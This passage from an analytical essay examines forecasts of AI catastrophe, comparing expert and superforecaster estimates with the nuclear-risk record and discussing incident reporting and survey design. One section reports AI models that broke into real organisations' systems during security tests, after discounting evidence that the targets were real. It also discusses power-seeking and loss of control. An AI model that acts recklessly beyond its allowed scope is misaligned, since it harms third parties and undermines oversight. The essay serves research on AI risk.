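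Todd's scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to include, some of his own forecasts were informal, and several questions measured the same rapid improvement. He also judged that most forecasters had correctly predicted no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

The panel's more recent forecasts already look slow. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists to forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the research group METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. That difference is encouraging, because in the XPT superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most.

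The same round included a question about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the superforecasters expected it in 2047. The record of forecasts about benchmarks so far suggests that these dates may be too late, but it is an uncertain guide to forecasts about whole occupations.

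### From capabilities to catastrophe

Someone can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating the risk of a catastrophe, because the risk also depends on what capable AI would do and how people would respond. Hadshar summarises an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that breaks the risk into such steps. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI capable of planning and seeking power by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build it, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build, and a 65% chance that some systems would then seek power in ways that did, say, over a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%.

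If AI progress convinced Carlsmith that the first step was certain, his estimate would rise from 14% to 21%. The other three numbers would still be judgments about incentives, engineering and control, and an AI's high score on a mathematics test is little evidence about any of them. Progress could lower one of them if better AI helped researchers make AI safe.

The XPT's organisers tested this link after the tournament by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So by their own account, even superforecasters who had been completely wrong about the arrival of such AI would still be far from the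 experts' view.

Part of the apparent rise may come from the broader wording of the follow-up question, which did not specify that AI had to cause human extinction. The tournament's superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

LEAP's answers suggest a stronger connection. If someone puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and considers the two scenarios equally likely, their overall estimate is 6%. If they become 90% sure of rapid progress, it rises to 9.2%. Panellists on both sides of the argument said the risk differs because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Similarly, in a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risks, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if language models were assumed to have reached certain capabilities.

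People who were surprised by AI's progress should therefore usually raise their estimates of the risk, unless they have learned something reassuring about the other steps. How far they should raise them depends on the conditional estimates, which the benchmark results do not test. Many superforecasters in the XPT doubted that AI would become so capable, but participants also argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down those in remote places. The mathematics results weaken the doubt about capability but not the other arguments.

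The economic forecasts show that AI's capabilities can advance without large effects soon following. People underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026 but correctly predicted that it would not yet have transformed growth or employment. A catastrophe might also lag behind capabilities, or never follow from them. It might equally arrive with less warning than a change in employment, which builds up across many workplaces.

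The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will help show which group better understood the pace of AI. The question about a catastrophe by 2030 will be much less informative if none occurs, because the absence of a catastrophe is only about 1.003 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast of 0.01% as under the experts' 0.35%.

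## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against the outcome, but many of the archives on nuclear war are open. One could therefore argue for adjusting estimates of AI catastrophe in the direction that would have corrected experts' estimates of nuclear war. This argument assumes that the nuclear estimates contained a known error, that historians have identified its causes, and that the same causes affect the AI estimates.

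People who use the nuclear record to adjust estimates of AI risk disagree about the direction. Someone impressed by the long peace would lower the estimates, while someone impressed by the hidden warheads in Cuba would raise them.

### A correction without a direction

The argument fails at its first premise because we can't measure an estimate's error without knowing the right probability, and nobody knows the right probability of nuclear war for any year of the Cold War. The long peace is strong evidence against only the highest estimates.

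Historians have found errors in both directions in the beliefs behind the estimates. American officials in 1962 did not know about the tactical warheads, which made the danger greater than they thought, or about Khrushchev's early retreat, which made it smaller. In the illustrative breakdown of the Cuban crisis, these discoveries together raised the risk from 0.45% to 1.25%, but lowered it to 0.125% for a reader who thought Kennedy would almost never have invaded. The same proportional changes would turn AI researchers' median estimate of 5% into 14% or 1.4%.

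Some causes of error push an estimate in a predictable direction. Neglecting unauthorised launches, as Kennedy's advisers did, would make an estimate too low. Civil defence officials had a reason to see a large danger, so their bias would make it too high. But historians can't tell which error was larger.

Some of the same causes affect estimates of AI risk. Answer formats can change these estimates enormously, but researchers showed this by asking people about AI, so the nuclear record isn't needed to establish it. Other possible causes are specific to AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that someone who believes this can reasonably expect some of the changes to be terrible. They also think that giving a high estimate has become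 a way to show commitment within the AI safety community. Both effects are plausible, but the officials and RAND consultants who estimated the risk of nuclear war came to the subject in other ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside mainly because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle determines who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

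The nuclear record still supports a weaker conclusion. During the Cuban missile crisis, a single undisclosed fact could change a careful estimate by a factor of several, and officials could not know how much they were missing. If people who estimate AI risk also lack important facts, their figures could be wrong by a similar factor in either direction, and a survey result of 5% would be a poor reason to rule out 1% or 15%. This supports using wider ranges and keeping better records of what forecasters believed, but not adjusting the AI figures up or down.

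### Weapons that people could count

By the time of the Cuban missile crisis, governments had lived with nuclear weapons for 17 years, and over the following decades they developed ways to manage the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no equivalent strategies and procedures exist yet for AI more advanced than people. Two of the dangers they expect from a possible race between the United States and China are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival might get ahead, or the race might start a war. The third, that people could lose control of the technology itself, is new. The Cold War estimates contain no evidence about it, because nobody feared that missiles would pursue their own aims.

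Past experience is also less useful because AI is changing quickly. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology. Even if the technology stopped changing, a short record would be weak evidence about the risk, because five years without a catastrophe would be likely at an annual risk of 3%.

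Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". American intelligence overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1962, but historians could later look for the true number. The abilities of an AI system have no agreed unit, so a historian who one day reads a company's files might still be unable to say how dangerous its best model was.

Those files may also stay closed. Governments released many of their Cold War records after decades of pressure from researchers, but companies have no general duty to open their archives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases of AI incidents lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to work out what caused an incident. The companies that build and run the systems can collect this information.

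In some ways, disclosure about AI is faster than disclosure about nuclear incidents was. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical incidents to a state office within 15 days. General Perroots's account of the 1983 alert took 32 years to become public.

### An event that is hard to recognise

A nuclear explosion in a city is unmistakable, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the difficulty of describing what an AI catastrophe would look like, which forecasters must do before they can estimate its risk. If terrorists released a biological weapon that they had designed with help from AI, for example, forecasters would have to decide how much help made it an AI catastrophe.

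The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much depends on such decisions. Besides deaths and financial losses, it counted damage to democracy, privacy and other things that are hard to measure. The researchers concede that their thresholds for these different harms may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and respondents would have been giving a probability for something that had already happened.

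Definitions also get lost when people report the results. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The full definition came further down, so a reader who stopped at the first sentence would not have known that a financial loss with no deaths could count.

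*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack and suggests nuclear winter as a closer comparison. Most victims of a nuclear winter would die of hunger, perhaps years later and far from any explosion, and people could argue about how many of those deaths the war caused. Deaths would be hard to attribute in the same way if AI caused a catastrophe through markets, governments or other weapons.

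The same event could be both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would encourage states to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If that led to a nuclear war, forecasters might disagree about whether to count it as one, the other, or both.

### AI incidents as near misses

Researchers have begun to keep records of AI failures. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database, which relies on public submissions, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Such a list might seem to offer the large sample of failures that Hellman and Lundgren lacked for nuclear war.

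Organisations that collect incidents disagree about whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents that have already caused harm. California also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody is hurt, and New York has adopted California's definition. The NORAD alarm of 1979 would not have counted under a rule like the European one, because it caused no deaths or damage. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, although other dangerous industries have such systems. Aviation, for example, has long had confidential reporting (*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, 2026).

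Interpreting a count of incidents also requires knowing how much AI is used. If reported incidents double in a year while use of AI quadruples, the number per use has halved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* therefore proposes dividing incidents by a measure of exposure and correcting for late reports and bursts of public attention. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI systems that act on their own, makes no claims about how common such failures are.

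One case from 2026 shows both the promise and the limits of this evidence. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In September it published a fuller assessment, in which it judged instead that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also regretted having made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

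American intelligence also reversed its judgment of the 1983 war scare, but took almost six years to do so. In both cases the first official account was too confident about what someone else believed. People who estimated the probability of AI catastrophe in August 2026 and relied on Anthropic's July account were using a judgment that the company soon withdrew.

Researchers can rerun AI incidents, a great advantage they lack with nuclear ones. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Reruns like these let an AI company measure how often a model continues. Hellman had to guess at the roughly comparable nuclear probability, because nobody can repeat the B-59 incident to see how often Captain Savitsky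 would fire.

Reruns of these tests still measure only one step, a break-in of this kind, and provide no data on the many further steps between it and a million deaths. In all four incidents the models kept to the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. When Anthropic tried to recreate the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

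Even the rate of such incidents depends on which transcripts are counted. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs in which a model attacked a real system, or one in 23,500. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven, or one in 69 million. To measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance, one would need to know how many runs had a real internet connection.

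Outsiders depend on Anthropic for all of this information. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff, which makes its account easier to check. Anthropic also urged other laboratories to review their own tests. If they do, the number of known incidents will rise even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

### Excessive alarm or good luck

People who think Cold War alarm was excessive can point to a poor record of predicting human extinction. Scouras says the successive theories about how nuclear war would end humanity were wrong. He attributes some to ignorance and understandable caution, but suspects that others lasted because campaigners thought the threat of extinction would strengthen the case for disarmament. Axios quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

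The failed theories are a good reason to ask anyone who predicts extinction from AI how it would happen, but they are weaker evidence that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The people Scouras criticises overestimated what a nuclear war would do, but they could still have been right about how likely one was. Scientists could also check some of the nuclear fears with physics. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of AI forecasts, point out that astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how size relates to frequency, whereas no such model exists for AI.

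Others, such as Pelopidas and Chatham House, think that luck played a large part in avoiding nuclear war. They would warn against treating the absence of an AI catastrophe as proof that companies have the technology under control. This warning applies to AI, but it doesn't make any particular estimate of AI risk more credible, because we could learn little about a different technology from how much luck the Cold War required.

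### Can governments act on these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates in policy, but not to forecasting as research. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that "experts say 5%" is not an explanation if the experts can't justify the figure. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, including a negligible risk. They do accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because experience can show who forecasts them well.

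The demand for an explanation is reasonable. But Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim they promise to defend in a later essay. As a reader objected in the comments, uncertainty about the risk should make them less sure of that claim too.

The best evidence for preferring rough numbers to vague words comes from Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues. But Open Philanthropy points out that most forecasts in that project were for only one to six months ahead, so their result is a poor guide to forecasts about 2100.

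*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's rough estimate as a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with about ten percentage points coming from AI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average of 5% in March 2026, with about three points from AI. The totals differ by a factor of more than three, but AI accounts for about 60% of each. A phrase such as "a serious risk" would have hidden both the disagreement and the agreement. But the meaning of a number can also change when someone else reports it. Ord's own estimate was for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes a permanent collapse that some people survive.

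Regulators have used numbers to assess dangerous technology before. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the wartime bomb project, developed early methods during an arms race for deciding how safe nuclear technology had to be. Engineers could test many parts of a reactor separately, but most steps towards an AI catastrophe involve nothing comparable that can be tested.

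A government can sometimes decide on a safety measure without a precise estimate of the risk, by working out how high the risk must be for the measure to be worth its cost. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes a similar approach to the risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth buying for $1 billion if the risk is above 0.1%, for $50 billion if it is above 5%, and for $500 billion if it is above 50%. Two advisers who put the risk at 2% and 12% would both buy the measure at $1 billion and reject it at $500 billion, so of the three prices, they would have to settle their disagreement only at $50 billion.

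This is a better use of the numbers than ignoring them or basing a decision on one median. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a burdensome restriction needs more support than a survey can provide, but a government that refuses to use numbers still has to assume something about the size of the risk.

### What to ask in the next survey

The survey should define the event by one kind of harm, such as a certain number of deaths within a stated time, and ask about financial damage separately. Otherwise nobody can tell which harm a respondent had in mind. It should also specify how large a part AI must play and whether a nuclear war that AI helped to start would count.

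Survey respondents should estimate the risk over several periods, perhaps five, 25 and 75 years. Their answers can show whether they expect the danger to grow or fade, and whether they have compounded the risk sensibly. If the periods start on the day of the survey, they will be the same length when someone repeats it.

The answer box should accept very small numbers, which Kestin and Soares grouped as "Under 5%". In a world of eight billion people, a 4% chance of extinction means 320 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000.

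The organisers should assign answer formats at random, so that readers can see how much of a figure depends on the format.

A fixed panel lets researchers separate changes of opinion from changes in who answers. Some members will leave, so the organisers should report results for those who stayed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. The organisers should also collect new answers before showing anyone the old ones, because Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later forecasters can start from published medians and barely move from them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that few experts understand both AI development and the fields in which it might do harm. A panel could therefore combine specialists with generalist forecasters and ask each specialist about the steps they know best.

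The organisers should ask which facts each respondent relies on, and how much the estimate would change if those facts were wrong. The Lugar survey recorded no reasoning, which is why Scouras could not explain its odd cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. A respondent might write that no AI model has broken into a real company's systems and gone unnoticed by its developer for months. If that later turned out to be false, researchers could see whose estimates had depended on it. Each fact needs a named source that can settle whether it is true. Open Philanthropy describes a seemingly precise 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. The two sources for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

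Finally, respondents should give one estimate with countermeasures and one without. This separates a warning, such as C. P. Snow's, from a prediction. The 272 experts did this, and their average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The researchers kept that description short on purpose and admit that experts may have imagined different policies. A future survey should list the measures. It also needs a clear baseline, such as "no new rules beyond those in force today", because companies already make their systems more controllable in order to sell them.

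Asking every panel member all of these questions would take hours, and people would drop out. The organisers could instead ask everyone the same few core questions and divide the rest among random groups.
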